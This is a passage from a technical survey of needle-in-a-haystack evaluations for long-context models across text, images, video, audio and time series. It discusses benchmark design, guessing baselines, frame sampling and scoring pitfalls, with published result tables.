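In another check, Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within 4 points of their scores with the problem only at the end. Repeating the problem in the middle instead was less reliable and left Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%. The copy at the end shows that a model can solve the problem in that prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model failed when the problem was only in the middle.

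Sometimes the test itself creates a position effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model returned all the needles in 25% of trials with four needles but in 85% of trials with eight. More needles should not make the task easier, but the script had placed more of the eight needles near the end, where the model found them more easily. In a replacement test with fixed positions and exact scoring, the model passed all 30 trials at up to 28,000 tokens.

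#### A cliff at one length

If a model fails above some length even with the needle right before the question, it probably can't process inputs of that size. If it finds that needle but misses earlier ones, the start of the text may have been cut off or fallen outside a sliding window. Some services report when an input is too long. When McKinnon sent 1,105,498 tokens to Gemini, it returned an error giving its limit of 1,048,576 instead of silently shortening the text.

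A sliding window produces a slanted edge on the usual grid because depth is a percentage. With a window of W tokens and an input of L tokens, the model can find needles only below a depth of

100 × (1 − W / L)

An 8,000-token window at the end of the input starts at 50% depth in a 16,000-token input, 75% at 32,000 and about 94% at 128,000. Averaging over depths would turn this sharp limit into a smooth decline as inputs get longer, which looks like dilution. Plotting the same results by the number of tokens between needle and question would show a sudden drop at 8,000.

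When length and depth both matter, a regression can estimate their effects separately. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 12B, with scores measured relative to an oracle baseline. Each doubling of the input length lowered the score by about 0.21, while moving the evidence from the start to the end raised it by about 0.26. A straight-line regression would miss a U-shaped effect of depth, so it helps to check the heat map first.

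#### Scattered misses

Sorting misses by needle instead of by position often helps, since one badly worded needle can fail at many positions and context lengths. Wrong answers can also show what the model found instead. In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Small-number answers will sometimes match by coincidence, but a difference this large suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem.

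Testers should also calculate what a model would score on a key-value test by picking a value from the text at random. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained small models on 96-token inputs and tested them on 768 tokens. The standard model scored about 42% when the answer was in the last tenth of the input and 21% when it was in the first tenth. Random picking would have scored 25%, so the 21% is no evidence that the model retrieved anything from the start.

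## Hiding needles in images and illustrated documents

Vision-language models divide each picture into small squares, turn the squares into tokens, and process these in one sequence with the text tokens. A tester can therefore build a haystack from photographs, scanned pages or illustrated web pages and vary its length and the needle's depth as before. The tester also has to decide how to measure the length of a picture, and whether the needle should be text or something visual that the model must recognise.

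### What counts as length

The simplest measure is the number of images, which Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2024) use in *Visual Haystacks*. It works well when the images are all about the same size. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongBench*, a set of long-context tests for vision-language models, instead count text and image tokens together. They allow one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, which matches how many recent models process images:

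image tokens ≈ width × height / 28²

A 256 × 256 pixel photograph is about 84 tokens and a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel one is about 5,350, so a haystack of ten images could be about 840 or 53,500 tokens long.

Models can also use very different numbers of tokens for the same image. Wu and colleagues built a model, MIRAGE, that compresses each image from 576 tokens to 32 so it can take in thousands of images. Some services shrink large images before the model receives them, which saves tokens but may blur the needle. A test report should therefore give the number of images, their resolution, and the token count for each model.

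### Why printed needles test only reading

Google tested Gemini 1.5 by printing a sentence with a secret word on one frame of a long video, and the model almost always found it. A model can pass such a test without recognising any objects, just by reading the text in each image and matching it to the question, as it would in a text test where the needle and the question share the same words. Large print across a photograph also stands out from the rest of the haystack.

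Wu and colleagues compared printed and visual needles in haystacks of ten images. Models that easily found the printed text did much worse on simple questions about the objects in a photograph.

Printed needles are still the right choice for testing search over scanned contracts. *Document Haystack* (2025) converts whole documents into page images and asks questions such as "What is the secret fruit in the document?" It also has a second set of needles that combine text with a picture. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) presents the same sentence both as ordinary text and as an image. If a model finds the text version but misses the image version, it probably had trouble reading the image, since the fact and the question are the same.

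### MM-NIAH: needles in illustrated web pages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the MM-NIAH benchmark in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*. They joined illustrated web pages into documents of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens, with about one picture for every 2,000 tokens of text and at most 36 pictures. Each document has either text needles or image needles. A text needle is a sentence such as "The pirate's treasure contains a compass." An image needle is a small picture pasted into one of the document's own pictures.

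The benchmark has three tasks, each with a text version and an image version:

- In retrieval, the model answers a question about the planted sentence, or picks which of four cartoons appears in the document.
- In counting, several sentences each say how many needles a little penguin counted, and the model must list the numbers. In the image version, it must list how many cartoons appear in each picture.
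- In reasoning, the model combines three planted sentences, or compares pictures. For example, it may have to judge from two video frames whether the camera moved left or right.

The paper's breakdown adds up to 16,486 questions, although its text gives a total of about 12,000. Each cell of the heat maps covers around 50 questions. Retrieval and reasoning answers are scored as right or wrong, while a counting answer earns credit for each correct number in the correct position.

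The table gives average scores over all lengths, in percent. These are results for 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Guessing | InternVL-1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, text | Near 0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Counting, text | | 29.8 | 78.6 | 99.4 |
| Reasoning, text | | 52.2 | 79.2 | 98.9 |
| Retrieval, image | 25 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 98.1 |
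| Counting, image | | 5.0 | 13.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, image | About 50 | 50.1 | 49.4 | About 99 |

The human scores are a generous upper bound, because the people tested had helped write the paper and could use their browser's search function. Even so, the models did no better than guessing, or only slightly better, on image retrieval and image reasoning.

Gemini scored 17.9% on image retrieval in the shortest documents, which have only about one picture, and 22.2% in the longest, so length does not explain this failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that models often failed to interpret the picture options and, in long documents, wrote gibberish.

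#### A counting score that measures alignment

The image-counting scores are easy to misread because a model can score zero even when it counts the cartoons in most pictures correctly. If the correct list is 0, 2, 1, 3 and a model overlooks the first picture, it may answer 2, 1, 3. Its counts for the other three pictures are right, but every number is in the wrong position.

At most five pictures in a document contain cartoons, so in a document with 36 pictures, a list of 36 zeros would score at least 31/36, or 86%. Gemini scored 6.4% on the longest documents, so it evidently had trouble producing one number per picture, whether or not it could spot the cartoons. In a separate check, Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini how many pictures a document contained, and it was right less than 10% of the time when there were more than five.

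A better version would label each picture and ask the model for the labels of those that contain a cartoon. A model that skipped a picture would then lose only the points for that picture, and one that answered with a list of zeros would score nothing.

#### Search software and visual training

InternVL-1.5's text retrieval score in the longest documents rose from 72.7% to 94.9% when search software passed it only the most relevant parts of the document, but its average image retrieval score fell from 28.0% to 26.0%. The image question is only which of the option pictures appears in the document, so its wording gives the software almost nothing to search for, and the software may discard the picture that contains the needle.

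MM-NIAH also showed that teaching a model to process images can damage its retrieval from text. InternVL-1.5 was built on InternLM2-20B, a language model that could find needles in 200,000 tokens of text almost perfectly. The visual training used inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and afterwards the model found text needles less reliably in documents longer than about 32,000 tokens. Repeating a language model's text tests after adding vision can reveal this kind of decline.

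### MMNeedle: finding one photograph in a grid

*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, whose benchmark is called MMNeedle, uses only photographs, from a public collection with captions called COCO. To build a test item, a script:

1. resizes each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels;
2. stitches photographs into square grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8;
3. gives the model one grid or ten, along with a caption for one of the photographs.

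The model must reply with the image number, row and column, or with "-1" if no photograph matches. Stitching photographs into grids gets around the image limits of commercial services. GPT-4o accepted only ten high-quality images at a time, but ten 8 × 8 grids contain 640 photographs.

The dataset has 40,000 stitched images and 280,000 needle-haystack pairs, half of which have no needle in the haystack. The published single-needle results use 1,000 examples with a needle and 1,000 without one for each setting. Existence accuracy is how often the model correctly judges whether there is a match. Index accuracy is how often it names the right image, and exact accuracy is how often it names the right image, row and column.

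With M images, each an N × N grid, the chance of guessing the exact position is

1 / (M × N²)

For ten 4 × 4 grids, the chance of guessing both the right image and the right cell is 1 / (10 × 16) = 1/160, or about 0.6%. The chance of guessing just the right image is 1 in 10. The table compares exact accuracy with guessing, again for models from 2024.

| Haystack | Photographs | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
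|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single photographs | 10 | 10% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| One 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 6.3% | 83.0% | 39.9% |
| Ten 2 × 2 grids | 40 | 2.5% | 81.8% | 45.2% |
| One 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 1.6% | 19.0% | 29.8% |
| Ten 4 × 4 grids | 160 | 0.6% | 26.9% | 6.1% |
| Ten 8 × 8 grids | 640 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o scored 26.9% on ten 4 × 4 grids, which is low but about 43 times the guessing rate. It named the right image 45.0% of the time, and in about 60% of those cases it also gave the right row and column. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing the wrong image.

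Claude 3 Opus did far worse on the same haystacks. It named the right image in 6.5% of them, below the 10% expected from guessing, but it answered "-1" about 35% of the time. When it gave another answer, it named the right image 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

#### Search or eyesight?

Difficulty depends on more than the number of photographs. GPT-4o did better with 160 photographs in ten grids than with 64 in one. A likely reason is resolution. An 8 × 8 grid measures 2,048 pixels on each side, but Claude 3 supported at most 1,092, so each photograph had to shrink to about 137 pixels wide. The researchers had found that people could not reliably recognise these photographs below 256 pixels.

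Low scores on the largest grids may therefore come partly from lost detail. A tester can check this by sending the needle photograph alone, enlarged but with no more detail than it had in the grid. If the model still can't match it to its caption, the failure has little to do with searching. Ambiguous captions are another source of error, because a caption such as "a man on a surfboard" could fit several of 640 photographs, but only one is counted as correct.

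### Claiming a needle that isn't there

The examples without a needle correspond to the no-needle control in the text tests. The table shows how often each model reported a match when there was one and when there was none. Each haystack has ten images.

| Photographs per image | GPT-4o: needle present | GPT-4o: no needle | Gemini 1.5 Pro: needle present | Gemini 1.5 Pro: no needle | Claude 3 Opus: needle present | Claude 3 Opus: no needle |
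|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 10.6% | 97.1% | 7.8% | 83.8% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 65.2% | 98.8% | 45.4% | 66.6% | 45.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 96.2% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 61.6% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 46.6% |

With 64 photographs per image, GPT-4o reported a match 99.8% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers didn't indicate whether the needle was present. Claude reported no match much more often, but did so almost as often when the needle was present as when it was absent. The difference was only 3 percentage points with 16 photographs per image and 8 with 64.

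Existence accuracy can be misleading by itself. The small open model Fuyu-8B scored 100% when there was a needle because it never answered "-1" (no needle), but it never picked the right image out of the ten.

MMNeedle's rules probably inflate the number of false claims. The scorer counts any reply other than "-1" as a claim, including replies in the wrong format. The prompt also asks for the photograph that "best matches" the caption, which may encourage a model to choose the closest match, although it explains how to reply if nothing matches. Asking first whether any photograph matches, and only then where it is, would separate the two decisions.

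*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* concludes that models with stronger retrieval tend to report more needles that aren't there. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but the pattern could partly reflect a willingness to answer. A model that almost never declines to answer rarely misses a real needle by declining, but it also nearly always reports a match when there is no needle.

### Visual Haystacks: a question about the right picture

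Wu and colleagues wanted a test that requires a model to find a photograph and examine its contents. A typical question is "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?" The truck is the anchor, which identifies the needle photograph, and the dog is the target. No other photograph in the haystack contains a truck, but some contain dogs. A model that looks for a dog in any photograph will therefore sometimes answer yes when it should answer no.

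The photographs come from COCO, and each haystack contains from 1 to 10,000 images. There are 1,000 questions with one needle and 1,000 with two or three. For haystacks of more than 100 images, Wu and colleagues used a subset of 100 questions to save money, so those scores are less precise.

The yes and no answers are balanced so that guessing would score 50%. In a check using the questions without the images, the language model Llama 3.1 scored 49.1%. The table gives the accuracy of the main 2024 models and two other systems on single-needle questions.

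| System | 1 image | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4% | 71.9% | 62.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| MIRAGE | 83.2% | 70.5% | 63.6% | 62.0% |
| Object detector | 90.2% | 86.9% | 81.7% | 77.5% |

Because guessing scores 50%, these percentages make the models look better than they were. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score s is k + (1 − k)/2, which gives

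k = 2s − 1

By this estimate, Gemini could answer 77% of the questions with one image but only 15% with 100. GPT-4o's share fell from 65% to 11%.

The result with one image is an oracle baseline, since there is nothing to search through. The object detector provides another ceiling. It checks every image separately for a truck, picks the one where it is most confident, and then looks for a dog there. It still scored 77.5% with 100 images, so the photographs contained enough visible evidence to answer most questions. The detector was given the names of the two objects, whereas the models had to work them out from the question, but that step is relatively easy.

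The position of the needle photograph also mattered, lowering accuracy by up to 25%. Gemini did best when the needle was near the start, and GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle. With five or fewer images, several open models did best when it was at the end. MMNeedle, by contrast, found that the needle's position among its ten images had little effect.

#### Why more needles can be easier

The multi-needle questions ask whether all the photographs with a truck contain a dog, or whether any of them do. With 100 images, Gemini scored 67.0% on these questions, almost 10 points higher than on the single-needle ones.

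If the question is whether any of three truck photographs contains a dog, a model that finds one with a dog can answer yes and ignore the other two. Similarly, if the question is whether all three contain a dog, one photograph without a dog is enough to answer no. To answer no to the first question or yes to the second, the model must check all three photographs. Testers should report results separately for answers that one photograph can settle and answers that require checking them all.

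### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models handle long visual inputs better, but the best models of 2025 still lost accuracy as the haystack grew. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested 46 models on tasks from Visual Haystacks and MM-NIAH, using the same five input lengths for every task. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average needle score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.7 to 73.4, that of GPT-4o from 79.6 to 57.1, and that of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 68.3 to 43.1. These averages combine yes-or-no questions with tasks where guessing scores almost nothing, so the decline is easier to interpret than the scores.

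Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, extended a 7-billion-parameter model's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by training it on questions about long documents. The model also improved on MM-NIAH, although they had not trained it on that task.

Small open models still do poorly on Visual Haystacks. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that four models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families answered only 66% to 68% of questions correctly when given ten images, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024. Yet a single attention head in each model picked out the right photograph 79% to 84% of the time.

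The gap is larger than it looks, because random guessing would pick the right photograph only 10% of the time but the right answer 50% of the time. By the formula above, an accuracy of 68% means that the model answered about 36% of the questions correctly without guessing. The models therefore often seem to locate the photograph internally and still answer wrongly. Some of these errors may come from failing to recognise the target object, which could be checked by testing the models with only the needle photograph.

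If distractors cause the errors, removing them should help. *ReToken* (2026) selects images from the haystack before the model answers, and its accuracy on Visual Haystacks was highest when it kept only a few. An older selection method tested in the paper had low accuracy when it kept few images and improved as it kept more, because a weak search can miss the needle when it keeps only a few images.

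*BERAG* (2026) trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-Llama-3, which had originally scored zero on MMNeedle with ten images. After training, it scored 97.1% on single photographs and 41.4% on 4 × 4 grids, surpassing GPT-4o's earlier scores of 97.0% and 26.9%. Its score stayed near zero on 8 × 8 grids, which the paper attributes to the part of the model that processes images. The paper suggests splitting each 8 × 8 grid into four 4 × 4 grids to give the model more detail from the same photographs.

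In some harder tests, the needle is a small detail in a crowded picture. *VisualNeedle* (2026) has 300 questions about such details. None of the nine models tested scored as high as 20% from a single view of the picture. With tools to crop and enlarge parts of the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56%, compared with 63% for the majority answer of a group of people.

The paper includes a control that replaces every enlarged crop with a black rectangle, so the model can still use the tool but learns nothing from it. This control would suit any test with such tools. On VisualNeedle, scores were 4 to 44 points higher with real crops than with black ones. On V* Bench, an older visual search test, all the models still scored at least 76% with black crops, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model found anything by zooming in.

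## Hiding needles in video and audio

A vision-language model usually receives a video as a series of still frames, which it turns into tokens as it would any other images. Software picks the frames, often at fixed intervals. If a short needle falls between two of them, the model can fail the question because it never received the needle.

### Does the needle reach the model?

Suppose the needle lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, and the software takes one frame every s seconds. The chance that at least one frame shows the needle is

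d / s, or 100% if d is at least as large as s

Sampling an hour of video every five seconds yields 720 frames. A one-second needle has a 1/5 chance of appearing in one of them, so even a model with perfect retrieval would score only about 20%, plus any correct guesses.

Fixed needle positions can hide this problem. Needles placed 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through the hour start at 360, 720 and 1,080 seconds, all multiples of five. If sampling starts at zero, the sampled frames catch every needle, but they would miss them all if each needle started two seconds later. Random start times avoid both extremes.

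Many systems also cap the number of frames, so the interval between sampled frames grows with the length of the video. Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025), a needle test for long videos, notes that models advertised for more than 10,000 frames were often trained on at most about 256. With 256 frames, the interval is 14 seconds in a one-hour video and almost two minutes in an eight-hour video.

The best protection is to count the frames that show each needle and report the smallest count. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) does this for its ReliaNeedle test, in which every needle appears in at least three frames. Checks also removed 275 of the test's 1,000 candidate questions, 32 of them because a model could answer without the needle. But ReliaNeedle's videos average only 101 seconds, and the needle fills about a sixth of that time, so the test involves little searching.

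#### What an hour costs

Sampling more frames catches more needles but fills the context window sooner, especially if the model uses many tokens per frame. The table lists the number of tokens that three models from 2023 and 2024 use for an hour of video at one frame per second, and the number that a small Qwen audio model uses for an hour of sound.

| Input | Tokens | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Video, LLaMA-VID | 2 per frame | 7,200 |
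| Video, LongVA | 144 per frame | 518,400 |
| Video, OmChat | 576 per frame | 2,073,600 |
| Sound, Qwen 3B | About 25 per second | About 90,000 |

### One odd frame: LongVA's test

In *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced V-NIAH, a visual needle test, along with their model LongVA. They inserted one unrelated picture as a single frame in a long video and sampled the video at one frame per second. They used five pictures, each with its own question, such as "Find the frame of a teddy bear. Where is this teddy bear?" Some pictures, including one in which the scientist is a panda, contradicted common sense so that a model could not answer from general knowledge.

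LongVA answered almost perfectly when given fewer than 2,000 frames, or about 33 minutes of video, and still did reasonably well at 3,000. It had trained on text and single images but never on video. Its language model had trained on texts of up to 224,000 tokens, the equivalent of about 1,555 frames. Another model, built on a language model with a 32,000-token window, failed beyond about 200 frames, roughly the number that filled its window. A text needle test of the underlying language model can therefore give an early idea of how many frames a video model will handle.

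Generating answers would have taken too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer along with the question and checked whether each answer token was the model's top prediction. This is almost as strict as exact match, because a model that passes would start its reply with the expected answer at temperature zero.

There are only five needles, and three of the questions have four answer options. If all five appeared equally often, a model that guessed at random on those three and got the other two wrong would score 15% on average.

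The test soon became too easy. *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) reports that many models scored above 99% on this kind of test, and it presents a harder version that inserts several images forming a path. The model gets the starting point, follows the path to the right needle, and answers a question about it. The task is much like following key-value threads in text.

### Order and counting

VNBench, a 2024 benchmark, adds questions about several needles. A script either edits the video by, for example, overlaying a word, or inserts images, such as a picture of fruit. The model has to retrieve a needle, put several in order, or count them. The answers depend only on the needles, so the script can reuse the same questions with any video, and it matters little whether a model saw that video in training.

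Frame sampling affects questions about several needles more than simple retrieval. If each of four needles independently has a 90% chance of appearing in the sampled frames, all four appear only 66% of the time. In the other 34% of cases, a model would give the wrong total even if it correctly counted every needle it saw.

VNBench has 1,350 multiple-choice questions, and none of its videos is longer than 15 minutes. In *NeMo*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise it for using static needles unrelated to the video, and note that Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on it at every video length.

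In *OmChat*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used their Temporal Visual Needle test to check whether a model can identify the order of images in a long video. Each of the 20 test videos joins 10 to 16 clips and lasts 16 to 24 minutes. They pasted three emojis from a set of 200 into three consecutive frames, and the model had to identify the sequence. A model that recognised all three emojis but guessed their order would be right one time in six.

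The inputs ranged from 13 to 444 frames, or about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens at OmChat's 576 tokens per frame. GPT-4o did best overall but got much worse at 222 frames, and its service did not accept 444-frame inputs. OmChat performed consistently across lengths and clearly better than LLaVA-1.5. If each cell of the grid used each video once, it had 20 trials and a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so small differences between cells could easily be due to chance.

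### Moving clips as needles

Emojis in consecutive frames test order but not movement. Hugging Face therefore used clips of 5 to 10 seconds as needles in TimeScope and placed them in videos of one minute to eight hours. The test has three tasks:

- For retrieval, one good frame is enough, as when the question asks which means of transport the video shows.
- For ordering, two to four clips show secret words on screen, and the model must list the words in order.
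- For motion, the model needs many frames from the same clip, for example to count how often a man swings his axe.

In July 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on videos longer than an hour. Qwen2.5-VL did well at ordering the printed words used as needles but fell behind on motion.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 models of different sizes all levelled off at about the same video length. Hugging Face concludes that more parameters don't automatically let a model handle longer videos. A shared limit on the number of frames could also explain the result. With 256 evenly spaced frames, a five-second clip in a one-hour video appears in a frame only 36% of the time, and a ten-second clip in an eight-hour video only 9% of the time. Rerunning the models with the needle's frames always included would show how much of the failure comes from sampling.

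Hu and colleagues made the needles harder to spot by building each video from many loosely related clips of the same television material, so the needle looks like its surroundings. The model gets a description of one or more clips and must reply with their start and end times, which is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. The full set has 31,378 automatically generated questions, and people checked a smaller set of 2,053. All 20 models tested in 2025 did much worse than people. The models ranked consistently across both sets, which suggests that errors in the automatic questions did not distort the comparison much.

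### Planted speech

A tester can hide a needle in audio by splicing in a spoken sentence or a noise such as a dog's bark. The choice matters because speech recognition can turn a spoken sentence into text, which a text model can then search without processing the audio.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AVOC*, compared a visual needle with a spoken one in videos up to an hour long. Both needles consisted of the words "The secret word is" followed by a random six-digit number. The visual needle was a caption on a single frame, and the spoken one was read by a synthetic voice in the soundtrack.

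Chen and colleagues' model, AVOC, discards many of the video and audio tokens before the language model reads them. It found both needles at nearly every length and depth, with a few weaker results beyond 3,000 seconds. OmniZip, an earlier method of the same type, got much worse at finding the caption beyond 2,000 seconds and the voice beyond 3,000. AVOC selects tokens partly by their relevance to the question, which gives it a large advantage over a memory whose contents must be chosen before the question is known.

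The good result with captions depends on dense sampling. In the needle test, AVOC received one frame per second. On ordinary video benchmarks, Chen and colleagues gave it only 320 frames of any video longer than 320 seconds, which is about one every 11 seconds for an hour-long video. At that rate, a caption on one of the hour's 3,600 frames would reach the model about 9% of the time. The spoken needle would still reach the model, because it receives the whole soundtrack.

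*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* calls Google's 2024 video and audio trials with Gemini 1.5 Pro inconclusive because they used only a single sample.

*Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) uses longer spoken needles. It joins recordings of articles from RACE, a set of English reading exams, into 20 to 80 minutes of speech. The needle is the one article that answers the question. The test has 100 questions for each combination of three needle positions and six audio lengths, or 1,800 in total.

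The context of the Qwen 3B model in this study holds about 21.8 minutes of audio. An ordinary call to the model cut longer recordings without warning. If the software keeps the beginning, the model receives only the first 48% of a 45-minute recording, and every needle deeper than that is missing. On a heat map, this would look like severe position bias unless the tester checked how many tokens reached the model.

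Planted speech is a suitable test for a product that answers questions about meetings, even though a model can pass it using only a transcript. Comparing the results with a transcript-only run shows whether the model gains anything from the sound.

### Planted sounds and silences

In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) planted needles that a normal transcript doesn't contain. They made edited copies of 360 real recordings in English and Chinese, each between 10 minutes and 2.7 hours long. Each copy has one to three edits of the same type: an added sound, a stretch replaced by silence or noise, or a change in volume or speed. People checked that each edit was audible and distinct from sounds already in the recording.

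Three linked multiple-choice questions follow. The model has to count the edits and locate one of them, work out what the speakers were discussing at that point, and relate this to another part of the recording. The score counts correct answers only up to the first error. A model that gets the first two right and the third wrong scores 2/3, while one that gets the first wrong and the other two right scores zero. With four options per question, guessing scores

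(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 3 = 10.9%

Huang and colleagues also wrote ordinary questions about the unedited recordings. The table shows the scores for both, in percent.

| System | Ordinary questions | Questions about edits |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4, question only | 40.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4, transcript | 59.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 62.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 72.3 | 20.9 |
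| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, audio | 74.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4, detailed written description | 80.2 | 61.4 |

The transcript helped a lot with the ordinary questions but hardly at all with the edits, which is good evidence that the planted sounds require listening. Correct answers to the ordinary questions are weaker evidence of listening, because GPT-5.4 got 40.9% of them right from the question and options alone, even after a filter had removed questions that a language model could answer without the audio.

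The written description includes the edits and serves as an oracle baseline. GPT-5.4 lost almost 40 points even with it, so some of the difficulty comes from the questions rather than the listening. The best audio model scored less than half as much as GPT-5.4. It was made by Alibaba's Qwen team, which also led the study. With only 360 sets of questions, the three-point gap between the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

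Models correctly answered the question about what was being discussed nearly as often when they had failed to locate the edit as when they had found it. Stopping at the first error therefore kept them from getting credit for many answers that didn't depend on the needle.

Comparing GPT-5.4 on text with Gemini on sound changes both the model and the input. *ReListen* (2026), which tests a method for finding evidence in these recordings, avoids this by using the same model to answer from every audio and text input.

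*VoxMem* (2026) hides its evidence in a speaker's voice or in background noise. One task is to link two conversations that share a background sound. Distractor conversations match the topic or the sound but give a different value or leave out the answer, and some questions have no answer in the audio. All the speech is synthetic, with voices chosen so that neither the voice nor the recording quality reveals which conversations are relevant. Spliced recordings need the same care because an abrupt join can reveal the needle, as it can in sensor data.

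### Long audio without a planted needle

*AudioMarathon* (2025) is a long-audio benchmark, not a needle test. It has about 6,600 items, totaling 392 hours of speech, sound and music, in recordings of 90 to 300 seconds. *Speech-XL* (2026) groups AudioMarathon's ten tasks into extracting what speakers say, classifying audio, and identifying features of the speaker. Some items are RACE articles read in a synthetic voice, with no unrelated articles added to lengthen the recording. Five minutes of sound is only about 7,500 tokens at Qwen 3B's rate, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles hour-long recordings.

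Two newer benchmarks use much longer natural recordings. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) has 3,840 questions about meaning and 1,198 about sounds that occur naturally in its recordings. *VoiceGiraffe* (2026) uses recordings of about an hour, and its questions require a model to combine evidence from distant parts. *VoiceGiraffe* criticises several earlier benchmarks for joining short clips to make long recordings. According to *HARP* (2026), most long-audio benchmarks use spoken conversations, and a model can answer the questions from the transcript.

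| Test | Planted needle | Length | Is a transcript enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AVOC*, spoken number | Yes | Up to 1 hour | Yes |
| *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* | Yes | 20 to 80 minutes | Yes |
| *LongAudioSpan*, edited copies | Yes | 10 minutes to 2.7 hours | No |
| *VoxMem* | Yes | Four history lengths | Mostly not |
| *AudioMarathon* | No | 1.5 to 5 minutes | For some tasks |
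| *MuLA-Bench* | No | About 47 minutes on average | Not for questions about sounds |
| *VoiceGiraffe* | No | About 55 minutes on average | Not for questions about sounds |

Natural recordings avoid audible joins and out-of-place needles, but the tester can't control where the evidence appears, so it is harder to tell what caused a low score.

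## Hiding events in time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as readings from a wrist motion sensor, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a house's power use. In these tests, the needle is a short event in a long recording. As with audio, the tester can plant the event or use one that occurred naturally.

Planting an event in a time series can leave an abrupt join, or seam, as splicing does in audio. A model can then find the event by its seam without recognising the event itself. The event can also lose its meaning outside its original surroundings.

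A few seconds of running are fairly easy to move into another person's recording. The arm swings in much the same way whether the runner was sitting or walking a minute earlier, so the movement still looks like running. An abnormal heartbeat is much harder to move because doctors judge it against the beats around it. A beat that comes 0.6 seconds after the previous one is early in a heart that beats once a second, but on time in a heart that beats 100 times a minute.

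### When an event can be moved

Zumarraga, Kaar and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Haystack*, turned this difference into a condition for planting events. If x stands for the event's readings and c for its type, such as running, a tester can move the event when

p(x | surroundings, c) ≈ p(x | c)

An event can be planted realistically in a recording if, once we know the event's type, the rest of the recording gives us almost no further information about its readings. Zumarraga and colleagues judged that wrist movements and household appliances meet this condition well enough, but that sleep stages and heart rhythms don't. Sleep runs in cycles, for example, so a piece of dream sleep in the middle of deep sleep would make no physiological sense. They therefore planted events in the movement and appliance datasets and used unedited stretches of the sleep and heart datasets.

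| Signal | Source | Channels | Readings | Input lengths | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist movement | Capture24, 151 people | 3 | 100 per second | 100 seconds to 2 hours | Planted |
| Sleep | 994 overnight laboratory recordings | 13 | 100 per second | 100 seconds to 9 hours | Natural |
| ECG | LTAF, 84 day-long recordings | 2 | 128 per second | 100 seconds to 2 hours | Natural |
| Household power | UK-DALE, 3 houses | 1 | One every 6 seconds | 15 minutes to 24 hours | Planted |

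Duration is a poor measure of input length for these datasets. A 24-hour power recording has only 14,400 readings, fewer than the shortest input from any other dataset. A 100-second wrist recording has 30,000 readings across its three channels, and nine hours of sleep data contain about 42 million.

#### Planting a movement

To plant a movement, a script takes it from another person's recording. Gravity and the position of the sensor give each channel a constant offset, so the script shifts the event's average to match its new surroundings:

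x′ = x − mean of the event + mean of the surroundings

If a channel reads 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 during the event and averages 0.2 in the new place, the shifted readings are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The script then fades the event in and out. At t readings into a fade of w readings, the event's weight is

α(t) = ½(1 − cos(πt / w))

This weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the event and the background count equally halfway through the fade. The shift may make still activities harder to recognise, because the script removes the wrist's average tilt along with the offset, and that tilt helps to distinguish sitting from standing.

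Zumarraga and colleagues paired events and backgrounds at random, so a few seconds of sport can appear in the middle of a night's sleep. This is unrealistic, but it stops a model from guessing the answer from people's usual habits. For several tasks they also inserted distractors of similar intensity, since a model could otherwise pass the task by detecting any disturbance.

#### Planting an appliance

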